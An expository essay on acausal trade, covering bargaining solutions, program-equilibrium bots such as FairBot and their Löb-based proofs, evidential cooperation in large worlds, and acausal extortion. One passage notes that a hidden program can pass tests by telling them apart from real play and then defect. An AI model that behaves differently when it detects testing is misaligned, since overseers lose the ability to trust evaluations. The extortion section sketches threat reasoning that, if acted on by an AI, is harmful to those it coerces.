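Requiring each agent to give exactly 10 units rules out some trades that other terms would allow. Suppose A puts its dependence at 0.5 and B puts its own at 0.3. B refuses to give 10 units because its expected gain is 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. But if A gives 10 units and B gives 8, which create 24 for A, A's expected gain is 0.5 × 24 − 10 = 2 and B's is 0.3 × 30 − 8 = 1.

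Finnveden derives a general condition for cases where at least one side can scale its contribution up or down. An agent's leverage is the benefit it creates per unit it gives up. There is a deal that both agents expect to gain from if the product of their two dependences and two leverages exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 × 3, or 1.35. In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob can make either for $6. Alice's leverage is therefore 6 and Bob's is 1. Each has a dependence of 0.1, so the product is 0.06 and no terms would suit both.

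When the terms can vary, however, the agents have to choose them. Suppose A and B predict each other almost perfectly and can each give any amount up to 10. If A gives 10 and B gives 5, A gains 5 and B gains 25. If A gives 5 and B gives 10, the gains are reversed. Both deals are better for both agents than no trade, as are countless others, and A and B must choose the same one without communicating.

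Decision theory alone does not single out one outcome. Treutlein generalises a theorem of Spohn's to show that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The agents therefore need a Schelling point, an option that each chooses because it expects the other to choose it too.

When the two sides are in identical positions, the choice is obvious. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) names two uncontroversial properties of a rule for judging outcomes. The rule should pick an outcome that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, and it should not depend on which party has which label. The second property requires A and B to gain equally, and the first then requires both to give the full 10.

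Now suppose that B is richer and can give up to 20, while A's limit is still 10. If A gives 10 and B gives b, A gains 3b − 10 and B gains 30 − b. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains,

(3b − 10) × (30 − b),

which is greatest when b is 16⅔. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal that does not leave the other worse off. These maximum gains are 53⅓ for A and 26⅔ for B, so A should gain twice as much as B, and b is 14. Two simpler rules are to equalise the gains and to maximise their sum. A gives 10 under all four.

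| Rule | B gives | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum of gains | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Nash | 16.7 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 14 | 32 | 16 |
| Equal gains | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that to get the full gains from trade, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of what the collaborators value. Treutlein agrees that an efficient outcome requires all parties to maximise the same weighted sum, but objects to setting the weights by putting everyone's values on a common scale, because that can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. For example, if B could give 40 units, maximising the simple sum in the table would require it to give them all, and B would lose 10 by taking part.

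The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid this because they are limited to deals that leave neither side worse off. They also give the same result whatever units each side uses, whereas the two simpler rules require someone to decide how much animal welfare is worth one paperclip. Treutlein concludes that the Nash solution could be a relevant Schelling point because plausible axioms support it.

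Yet Finnveden tentatively favours equal expected gains in a similar problem. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any sum, and each has a dependence of 0.5. Both expect to gain if Bob sends between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden's suggestion of about $2.33 makes their expected gains equal, while the Nash solution would have Bob send $2.25. Two writers working on the same question favour different rules, so civilisations with no common history can hardly count on choosing the same one.

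The agents may also disagree about what happens without a deal, which is the baseline for measuring gains. Treutlein points out that no actual bargaining takes place that could break down. The baseline might be each side pursuing its own values, or it might include a threat by one side to do something harsher to improve its bargaining position.

If the guesses differ, a trade that both sides want can fail. Suppose A follows the Nash solution and helps only if it predicts B will give 16⅔, while B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and will give only 14. Neither helps, although both would have gained under either rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes such failures between AI systems whose developers trained them separately on different but reasonable ideas of fairness.

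A could avoid this failure by accepting any deal that leaves it slightly better off, but if B predicted this, B would give barely more than 3⅓. A more robust policy is for each agent to cap its partner's gain at what its own rule would award the partner. A then limits B's gain to 13⅓, and B limits A's to 32. They can meet both limits exactly if A gives 9 and B gives 13⅔. Each does somewhat worse than under its own rule but much better than with no trade, and neither could have gained more with a greedier rule. But each must now predict the other's idea of fairness as well as its willingness to trade.

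### Taking the benefit and giving nothing

B seems to do best by letting A make the paperclips and keeping its own 10 units. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raised this objection to one of the post's examples, in which a student of history learns that an ancient civilisation paid for apples left in particular places by donating to charity. She leaves an apple in the right spot, hoping that a surviving descendant will send $50 to a charity she likes. The commenter pointed out that if the descendant checks for the apple, placing it can cause the donation in the ordinary way. If nobody can check, she might as well keep the apple, unless what the descendant expects of her somehow depends on what she does.

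Defenders of acausal trade answer that the partner's prediction includes any plan to cheat. In *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, one of them adds that B can't defect after waiting for A to comply, because B will never see A comply and their acts have no order in time. Suppose A predicts B's choice correctly with probability r, whichever choice B makes, and helps only when it predicts that B will help. The dependence is then 2r − 1, as with the near-copy, so B does better by helping when r exceeds 2/3.

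A also does not need to check afterwards what B did. Oesterheld, in *Invitation to comment on a draft*, compares this to playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, where a player only needs to know before choosing that the copy reasons similarly.

These replies address the temptation to back out after receiving the benefit, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, but not the causal theorist's objection that B cannot control what A does. If A's predictions are right less than two-thirds of the time, cheating is the better choice even on evidential grounds, because B can expect more from it.

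### Whether "acausal" is the right name

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* prefers the term "information-based trades" because "acausal" describes only what these trades are not. In an ordinary trade, the parties usually interact at two points, first to learn each other's demands and later to check that the other has delivered. A trade can lack either interaction or both, and in the paper's view the cases people call acausal lack both.

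Some contributors to LessWrong treat total causal separation as an extreme case of a very common situation, in which people act on predictions of each other. Someone who puts a coin in a vending machine predicts that it will dispense a drink, and the owner installed it because he predicted that people would pay. On this view, ordinary trade is acausal trade with some communication added, and rough predictions are enough to support trade.

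Other commenters on the post reply that the term refers precisely to the lack of any causal channel, direct or indirect. One says that normal trade depends mainly on one party's act causing the other to reciprocate, and that agreeing and checking are secondary. The vending machine fits this description. A CDT agent will use it because inserting the coin causes the drink to drop, but she won't make paperclips for B. Everyday trade is evidence that people can act on rough predictions of one another. The word "acausal" still marks a real difference, because everyday trade doesn't show that people have reason to help when helping can't cause anything in return.

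Two agents with no contact can still know about each other. The commenter who dismissed the fictional aliens in *Acausal Now* could imagine trading with humans who had gone beyond the cosmological horizon, where the expansion of the universe prevents any further contact. Those humans would be as cut off from Earth as A is from B, but because of their shared heritage, each side would know that the other had existed, roughly what it valued and how it tended to reason. A has to guess all of this about B, and this ignorance makes B harder to predict than the lack of contact does.

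## How agents could predict one another's choices

A and B can trade only if each bases its policy on a prediction of the other's, which leads to a regress. A computer program with the instruction "run the other program and do what it does" works against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects. But when two such programs are paired, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

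Game theorists study this regress in program games. Each player submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before cooperating or defecting. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player would do better by submitting a different one. In the examples below, A and B submit the programs, and cooperating means helping. The payoffs are those of the previous section: 20 each if both help, 0 each if neither does, and, if only one helps, −10 for the helper and 30 for the other.

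*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, found by earlier theorists, that avoids the regress. The program, known as CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium, because if one player switched to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect and the player who switched would get at most 0 instead of 20. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two defect against each other. Civilisations that evolved apart are very unlikely to have identical decision procedures, so they need a way to predict each other's behaviour without matching text.

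### Simulation with a random stop

The regress ends if each program has some chance of acting without running the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability e, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action.

Suppose A and B both submit this program with e set at 0.1. A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which has its own 10% chance of cooperating at once, and otherwise runs A's. Counting A's own program as the first level, the expected length of the chain is

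1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/0.1 = 10 levels.

About one chain in 200 goes past 50 levels, but the probability that a chain never stops is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that, and so on up to the top. A therefore always cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does B.

B also has no reason to cheat. Suppose B submits some other program, which helps with probability q when it plays against A's. A's program then helps with probability 0.1 + 0.9q, so B expects

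30 × (0.1 + 0.9q) − 10q = 3 + 17q.

This is greatest when q is 1. The dependence is 1 − e, or 0.9, which is far above the 1/3 needed to make helping worthwhile, so B would gain by cheating only if e were above 2/3. Because of the random stop, A helps a program that always defects one time in ten and loses 1 unit on average.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only inside the simulation. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the method also has the practical advantage of working on programs that are too hard to interpret for anyone to prove much about them, such as large neural networks.

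This method breaks down with three players. If each program simulates both of the others unless it stops, then at e = 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so there are about 357 of them ten levels down. The process is certain to end only if e is at least one half, and the programs would then help blindly at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program control the random numbers that its simulations receive, so that each simulation runs to a smaller depth than the program that started it. With a shared source of random numbers, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold it down to. Without one, simulation cannot reach all the equilibria that Tennenholtz showed to be possible. Civilisations that have never been in contact have no shared source of random numbers, so the weaker result applies to them.

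### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do without running it. FairBot, the simplest program of this kind, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues have it look for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs by giving each program a code number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

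FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This case is much less obvious, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do. All of them either guessed that the copies would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

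His proof uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem implies that, for any statement P, whenever the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P.

Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, as its instructions require, making P true. So "if P is provable, then P is true" follows from FairBot's code and can itself be proved from the axioms. By Löb's theorem, P can then be proved too, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

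The theorem seems to produce a proof of P from nothing. Its own proof relies on a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to their own provability. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then the axioms prove "if S is provable, then P", because that is what S says.
2. The axioms also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that they can describe.
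3. Putting these together gives a proof of P. By hypothesis, P is true if it is provable, so P is true.
4. The first three steps have shown that if S is provable, then P. But this is S, so S now has a proof.
5. Since S is provable, P follows.

The two programs do not have to be copies, so A and B can each write their own version of FairBot. If there is a proof that both versions cooperate, each version finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both do. Löb's theorem therefore applies to the statement "both cooperate". Barasz and colleagues show that the programs cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common.

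A FairBot can also cooperate with a simulator. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses this kind of pairing. Suppose that A submits the program with the random stop and B submits FairBot. If there is a proof that A's program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates. A's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it is then certain to cooperate. The statement that A's program is certain to cooperate is therefore again true if it is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is provable, so both programs cooperate.

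FairBot wastefully cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. The extra check needs stronger axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector means proving that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. This requires knowing that the axioms FairBot uses are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so for this check PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

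Small differences in a policy's wording can change the outcome completely. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though the policy sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof one could find into a proof of the same length for the other. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. So if A used FairBot and B used CupodBot,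 A would gain 30 and B would lose 10, although each would have helped a suitable partner.

### Agents with limited computing power

The original FairBot considers proofs of any length, which no physical computer could do. A limited version considers only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two limited FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The regress doesn't use up the limit because a short proof can describe an enormous search without carrying it out. When k is 10^100, for instance, writing it down takes only 333 binary digits.

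Critch's more general result covers pairs of different agents, under four conditions. The first is that the proof system can represent any computation, write large numbers compactly and use abbreviations. The second is that proving that a proof exists does not take vastly more symbols than the proof itself. Critch thinks it reasonable to expect the two lengths to grow in proportion.

The third condition is that each agent is "fair", meaning that it cooperates whenever a proof within its limit shows that the other cooperates with it. This limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the other agent's program. If the second condition holds in the proportional form that Critch expects, an allowance of slightly more than six times the square of that length is enough. For a program of 1,000 symbols, this is a little over six million symbols. Finally, both agents' basic limits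 must exceed some threshold. Critch shows that this threshold exists but does not calculate it.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the cooperation of two limited FairBots in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI systems wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The project also replaced Critch's expectation about proportional growth with a theorem for one proof system. Its bound is much looser, a polynomial of degree 16, but this suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than k.

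But full access to the code does not make every opponent predictable. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues examined, nine remain undecided. In each, one program cooperates or defects because its own search has failed, and the other has to prove that the search fails within its own length limit. Proving that a search of length k fails may take more than k symbols, and how many more is an unsolved problem in logic.

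### Estimates in place of proofs

Critch says that in the usual account of acausal trade, the two civilisations reach agreement by simulating each other. He argues that this takes more computation than necessary. A simulation has to run every level of the nesting, while an argument can refer to the other side's argument without reproducing it. Besides Löb's theorem, he recommends a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if mutual cooperation is provable, then it happens". If mutual cooperation were provable, this weaker statement would be provable too, so both agents would cooperate. That reasoning proves the weaker statement, and both agents can find it, so both cooperate. The proof takes six lines of logic and doesn't need a sentence like S.

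Critch also suggests that a civilisation work out what others in general would accept, which takes less knowledge than modelling one partner closely. Commenters disagreed about whether such shortcuts work. One thought they plausibly do, because people predict one another fairly well from general facts about governments, cultures and economies, without simulating each person. Another replied that, with arbitrary partners, probably only a perfectly accurate simulation would secure the benefits of trade. The first then granted that other universes may not be orderly enough for less accurate methods to work. A third thought that some simulation would remain worthwhile alongside other methods, and that stand-ins needing less computation could replace its inner levels.

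The theorems support Critch's comparison when each side has the other's code, but they don't settle how well agents could predict each other from rough generalisations. A trade can be worthwhile even if the predictions are imperfect, but A has to know how B's behaviour depends on A's, and it may not be able to learn that from facts about what most civilisations do.

Replacing proofs with probabilities causes trouble even when the predictions are perfect. If A and B each help with exactly the probability that the other will help, any shared probability is consistent, from neither helping to both helping for certain. A program called NicerBot resolves this by helping with a probability slightly higher than the one it predicts for its opponent. According to the post *prediction based robust cooperation*, NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With the payoffs used here, if A's NicerBot adds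 0.1 to its estimate, B can help only 90% of the time and A will still always help, so B expects 30 − 9 = 21 instead of 20. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because it is certain to help only if its opponent is.

Recent experiments show that large language models can reason usefully about each other's code without formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models played repeated games by submitting programs that could read the opponent's program. The best models scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about such code, and in two-player games the models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. However, the models could read the code directly, and the games had more than one round.

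### When neither side can read the other's code

Program games show that mutual prediction need not be contradictory. Two conditional policies can depend on each other and still produce definite actions, and both agents can end up helping. The theorems assume, however, that each program is told which opponent it faces and given that opponent's code.

Reading code is also an ordinary causal channel. A player who submits a different program changes what the opponent's program reads, so even a CDT agent has reason to submit FairBot. The non-causal question arises once the programs are running. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so a causal theorist might say that each FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that it is logically impossible for one FairBot to defect while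 the other cooperates. This is a strong reply for programs already running on known code, but it doesn't explain how a civilisation should choose its policy when nobody can read that policy.

Duclaux and colleagues studied program equilibrium with hidden code, where each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They proved that when each player settles on a single program, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection, because either player in a cooperating pair could switch to a lookalike that defects and still receive the other's cooperation. Testing a program on sample cases doesn't prevent this if the program can distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

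A and B are in an extreme version of this position, because changing A's policy cannot change what B believes about it. The theorem assumes that each player chooses its program while holding the other's fixed, as a causal theorist would. An EDT agent could reject that assumption if its choice of policy was evidence about B's, and an FDT agent could reject it if both choices came from the same procedure. So without readable code, program equilibrium adds nothing to the case for trade, which rests on the disputed kinds of dependence that those theories recognise.

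Programs in a program game can cooperate with only partial knowledge of their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. They measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs required 80% confidence that they faced a suitable opponent, signals about behaviour led only to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but to full cooperation in every simulated population at 0.48. Requiring only 50% confidence lowered the threshold to 0.14. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

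The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs. But on this measure, general knowledge of which kinds of agents exist counts as zero transparency, because A would have the same knowledge whichever program B ran.

Critch's theorem covers any two agents that are fair in his sense, however they are written, which suggests that distant agents might need less than each other's full code. A might need to establish only that B is fair. But A would have to infer this from general facts about how minds develop, which could make B's fairness probable but could not prove it, and a FairBot defects if it has no proof.

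## Trade among many civilisations in a large universe

A had to work out a great deal about B in order to trade with B, but evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require a particular partner. An agent who follows EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the choices of a vast number of distant agents who think somewhat as she does. If she gives some weight to what others value, she should expect more of them to do the same, and some of them will then serve her values.

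Oesterheld set out the idea in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". He begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who replies "C" gives each other player $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. Replying D brings a player $5 more whatever the others do. Yet each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

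Suppose the dependence between a player's choice and each of the other nineteen players' choices is d. Replying C costs her $5 and raises the amount she expects to receive from the others by 19 × d × $2, so C is better when d exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. With only one other player, C would not be worthwhile even if that player were a perfect copy of her, because she would give up $5 and gain only $2. With a thousand others, C is better when d exceeds 0.0025.

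Oesterheld's distant agents are in a similar position. One might care only about reducing suffering and live where little is left. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Another agent, far away, might love art and live in a world that is rich in art but full of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can treat her own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too.

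The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work on ECL from 2017 to 2025 in its *Overview* and says there that the subject is not currently a research priority.

### A million weak links

Suppose a million distant agents have values different from hers. Her choice has a dependence of 0.0001 with each of them, and each one who helps adds 0.3 units of what she values. Helping costs her 10 units. If she helps, the number of others she expects to help rises by

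1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,

and together these agents add 100 × 0.3 = 30 units. Her net gain is 20 units, the same as A's when A and B both help, although each distant agent accounts for only 0.00003 of a unit.

She needs to know roughly how strong the dependence is on average, but not how it is spread. The expected gain is 30 units whether a hundred of the million are near-copies whose choices always match hers and the rest have no link with her, or all million have the same faint link. If the average were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the others would add only 9 units, and nobody has a method for telling those two averages apart.

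According to Oesterheld, she can have reason to help a civilisation that can do nothing for her, because her choice is also evidence about whether agents she cannot help will help her. Treutlein gives the example of a ring in which the first player benefits the second, the second the third, and the third the first. She has no equivalent of A's conditional policy towards B, since she is not rewarding anyone in particular. Treutlein regards ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on the similarity of their reasoning instead of simulating each other. He thinks humans might manage this, but that trade through simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

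### When like-minded agents compromise too

The calculation above leaves out the distant agents who share her values. Her choice is also evidence about what they will do. If she diverts resources to other people's values, she should expect more of these agents to do the same, and she loses what they would otherwise have produced.

Suppose each helper gives up 10 units to create 30 units of help, as A and B did, and divides the help equally among 100 other value systems, so each gets 0.3 units. If all 101 value systems are equally common, about 10,000 agents share hers. With the same dependence of 0.0001, she should expect one more of them to compromise if she does, which loses her another 10 units and reduces her net gain from 20 units to 10. If her dependence with like-minded agents is 0.0002, she should expect two more to compromise, and the gain disappears. Above that, she does better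 to pursue her own values. In a much larger population, her own 10 units matter less, and she can still gain from the trade until her dependence with like-minded agents is three times as strong as with the others.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL can guide the choices of humans, early AI systems or, probably, superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Oesterheld, by contrast, argues that agents with different values can still be correlated in whether they decide to cooperate. Both claims could be true. Whether the trade works depends on the ratio between the two kinds of correlation, and in this example a ratio of three is enough to prevent it, however many agents there are.

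### Treutlein's model

Treutlein formalised the idea as a bargaining problem. Each player is a separate universe with a civilisation in it, and each has a type, which specifies its values and what it can do to advance its own values and those of others. The players know how many of them there are, but each knows only its own type. All start from the same probabilities for the types and then update on their own type, so a player may think that others are likely to resemble it. Because the players already know their own types, the model excludes deals that agents might strike before they exist.

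Two assumptions keep the mathematics manageable. Value adds up across universes, and the players treat all universes alike apart from the types in them. A player of type t then expects a total of

own production + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × v(t′, t).

Here n is the number of players, p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to another player having type t′, and v(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ produces for type t. The sum covers all types, including t itself. When n is large, a player's own production hardly matters, and type t gains from a compromise if

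Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from type t′ compromising) > p(t | t) × (loss from type t compromising),

where the sum now covers only the other types. So whether a trade is worthwhile depends on what each type believes about how common the types are. If a player is certain that everyone else shares its type, it has nothing to gain. Treutlein also considers agents who do not reason in this way. When n is large, their presence has the same effect as a lower probability for their type, so it matters only if such agents are more common among some types than others.

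One of his examples shows why the number of players matters. Each player is equally likely to be either of two types, and players of the same type always act alike. A player can pursue its own values, which produces 3 units for its own type and none for the other, or compromise, which produces 2 units for each. With two players, each can expect at least 4.5 units from pursuing its own values and at most 4 from compromising. With eleven players, each expects 22 units if everyone compromises and 18 if nobody does.

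Holders of rare values can gain too. In another example, one type is three times as common as the other, and both types agree on these proportions. The Nash bargaining solution, with each type weighted by how common it is, leaves the common type about 23% better off than without a compromise and the rare type about 55% better off.

Treutlein's assumption that everyone starts from the same probabilities is unrealistic, as he acknowledges. Civilisations with different histories and science could reach quite different estimates of how common their own values are. He warns that dropping the assumption could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis".

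Some members of a large group may also do better by leaving and trading only with each other, a problem that two traders never face. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each if they ignore one another. The first two can easily help everyone, but the third can hardly help anyone. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 units each and the third 5.67, although the third contributes nothing to the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

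In a second example, two players get 5 units each and a third gets 15 when all pursue their own values. If the first two pursued a goal they share instead, they could get 8 each, but the third would get 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so any proposal gives one side a reason to refuse. Treutlein proves that a stable deal always exists when value adds up across universes, provided that anyone who leaves the deal must expect the least favourable bargain the others might make among themselves. A stable deal may therefore leave the third player worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

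### How doubt reduces the gains

As shown earlier, A has no reason to help B if B has less than a one in three chance of existing. With many agents, this doubt lowers the expected number of helpers. Leaving like-minded agents aside, if each of the million has only a one in ten chance of existing, the expected 30 units fall to 3, but ten million such candidates would bring the total back to 30.

Doubt about the universe as a whole is different because it affects every candidate at once. If there is only a one in four chance that the million exist, the expected 30 units fall to 7.5, and helping is no longer worthwhile. But a hypothesis with enough agents could make helping worthwhile even if it is improbable. Treutlein mentions a similar argument that any credence in EDT may be enough to take ECL seriously, since much more is at stake if EDT is right. An agent who accepts such arguments bases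 her decisions on her least reliable estimates.

Agents who can vary how much they give also respond to doubt by giving less, as A and B did. When a trading network has fewer members, each member also has less reason to contribute. Stuart Armstrong called this the "double decrease".

Suppose each agent in a network can produce something that all the others value, and that producing g units costs her g²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If she can count on m others to match whatever she gives, her expected gain is

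m × g − g²/2.

The gain is greatest when g equals m, and is then m²/2. With ten others, each agent gives 10 units and gains 50. With five others, each gives 5 and gains 12.5, so halving the number of partners cuts the gain to a quarter. But in a network where each member made a separate gift to each of the others, and all were sure to take part, halving the number of partners would only halve the gain.

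The table shows what Treutlein's formulas imply for a model with two types. Value grows with the square root of spending in one version, as it did for A and B, and with the logarithm in the other, where returns diminish faster. The logarithmic figures assume a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root value | Gain with logarithmic value |
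|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

If value is logarithmic in resources, the first resources an agent spends on a neglected goal achieve a great deal and take very little from her own goals, so they are worth spending even when she is unsure of her partner. Treutlein links this case to Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", where reaching a deal matters far more to each side than getting a larger share of it. How much this doubt weakens ECL therefore depends on how quickly distant civilisations run out of useful things to do for their own values, which nobody knows.

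### Infinite totals

Treutlein's model has a finite number of agents, but he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. An infinite universe may already contain an infinite amount of everything anyone values. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged, so helping other agents would then seem to achieve nothing.

Counting only the differences that the agents' choices make does not solve the problem. Suppose infinitely many agents share one agent's values, infinitely many have other values, and all of them do as she does. If she helps, each agent with other values adds 0.3 units for her and each like-minded agent subtracts 10. If we sort them into groups of 100 agents with other values and one like-minded agent, each group brings her 30 − 10 = 20 units, so the total gain is infinite. If we instead sort the same agents into groups of 30 and one, each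 group brings her 9 − 10 = −1 unit, so the total loss is infinite. Both groupings include every agent exactly once, because there are infinitely many of each kind.

One remedy is to draw a sphere around the Earth, calculate the average gain per agent inside it, and let the sphere grow. If agents with other values outnumber like-minded ones by about 100 to 1 throughout space, the average converges to a positive number. But this makes the value of an outcome depend on where the agents are as well as on what they get. It also does not cover universes that are not parts of a single space.

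Treutlein finds it plausible that solving these puzzles would not change his conclusions. He worries more that there may be a continuum of agents with a continuum of values, which a model with a finite list of types might not represent even approximately.

### Which premises could anyone test?

ECL requires a very large universe with many civilisations. Enough of them must reason in ways correlated with ours, and we must be able to estimate what they value and produce some of it from here.

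The size of the universe is a question for physics. Oesterheld's argument does not depend on one particular theory, since it would work equally well with infinite ordinary space or with the many worlds of some interpretations of quantum mechanics. Treutlein considers such a universe probable, citing the physicist Max Tegmark but no measurements. Measurements of the curvature of space are compatible with both an infinite universe and a finite one much larger than the part we can see. Astronomers might one day find signs that space is small and closed, but no observation could confirm that it is infinite.

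If space is infinite and conditions vary in the same way everywhere, there are infinitely many civilisations, because anything with a fixed chance of arising in each region arises infinitely often, and the Earth shows that civilisation has some chance. In a finite universe, the number depends on how rarely life and intelligence begin. Our own existence is only weak evidence about that, because we could not have found ourselves anywhere without them. Finding nearby life that began separately from ours would be much stronger evidence that life, at least, is common.

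The premise about values is also factual, but ECL requires less knowledge of values than a trade with B does, because an agent needs to know only roughly how common different values are. Oesterheld thinks that evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about this, but all of that evidence comes from one planet. Treutlein leaves open whether values fall into a few clusters or vary almost from agent to agent. If they vary that much, a larger universe might not help, since each new agent would bring new values to serve.

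Supplying goods at a distance requires recipients who care about what happens here, as B had to, and who gain from each additional region that contains what they value. Treutlein assumes that value adds up across regions, which does not fit agents who care about, for example, average happiness across the universe.

The premise about correlated reasoning is partly philosophical, since causal theorists deny that such correlations give anyone a reason to help, and there is no agreed account of which agents count as similar. Treutlein adds that an agent cannot work out what others would do before choosing, because they are trying to work out the same thing about agents like her, so she has to make some choices while still forming her beliefs about the others. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected this with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

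Experimenters on Earth could measure how closely the choices of similar people, or similar AI systems, match, but they could not check whether the same correlation extends to minds beyond the reach of any signal. An agent who gives up 10 units will observe the same things afterwards whether a hundred distant agents helped her or none did.

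## How extortion without contact would work, and whether refusal defeats it

In every trade described so far, both sides expect to gain. An extortionist could use the same kind of link between choices to take something and give nothing back. Suppose that E, a civilisation as far out of A's reach as B is, wants A to spend resources on something only E values. E could offer to give some animals happy lives in return, as B did, or it could adopt a policy of making animals suffer unless A complies, and leave A to infer that policy.

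### What an extortionist needs

Such a threat requires four things. A must be able to predict E's policy. That policy must be to do harm only if A refuses, since A has no reason to comply if the harm comes either way. E must have a reason to carry out the harm at a point when doing so gains it nothing. A must comply because of its prediction, so that it would not have complied if E had no such policy. Because no signal passes between them, E cannot check whether A complied and has to act on its own prediction of what A does.

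Suppose that complying costs A 10 units and gives E 10, while punishment costs A 100 and E 1. If A complies with probability c, the threat is worth

10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

to E. It pays only if c exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

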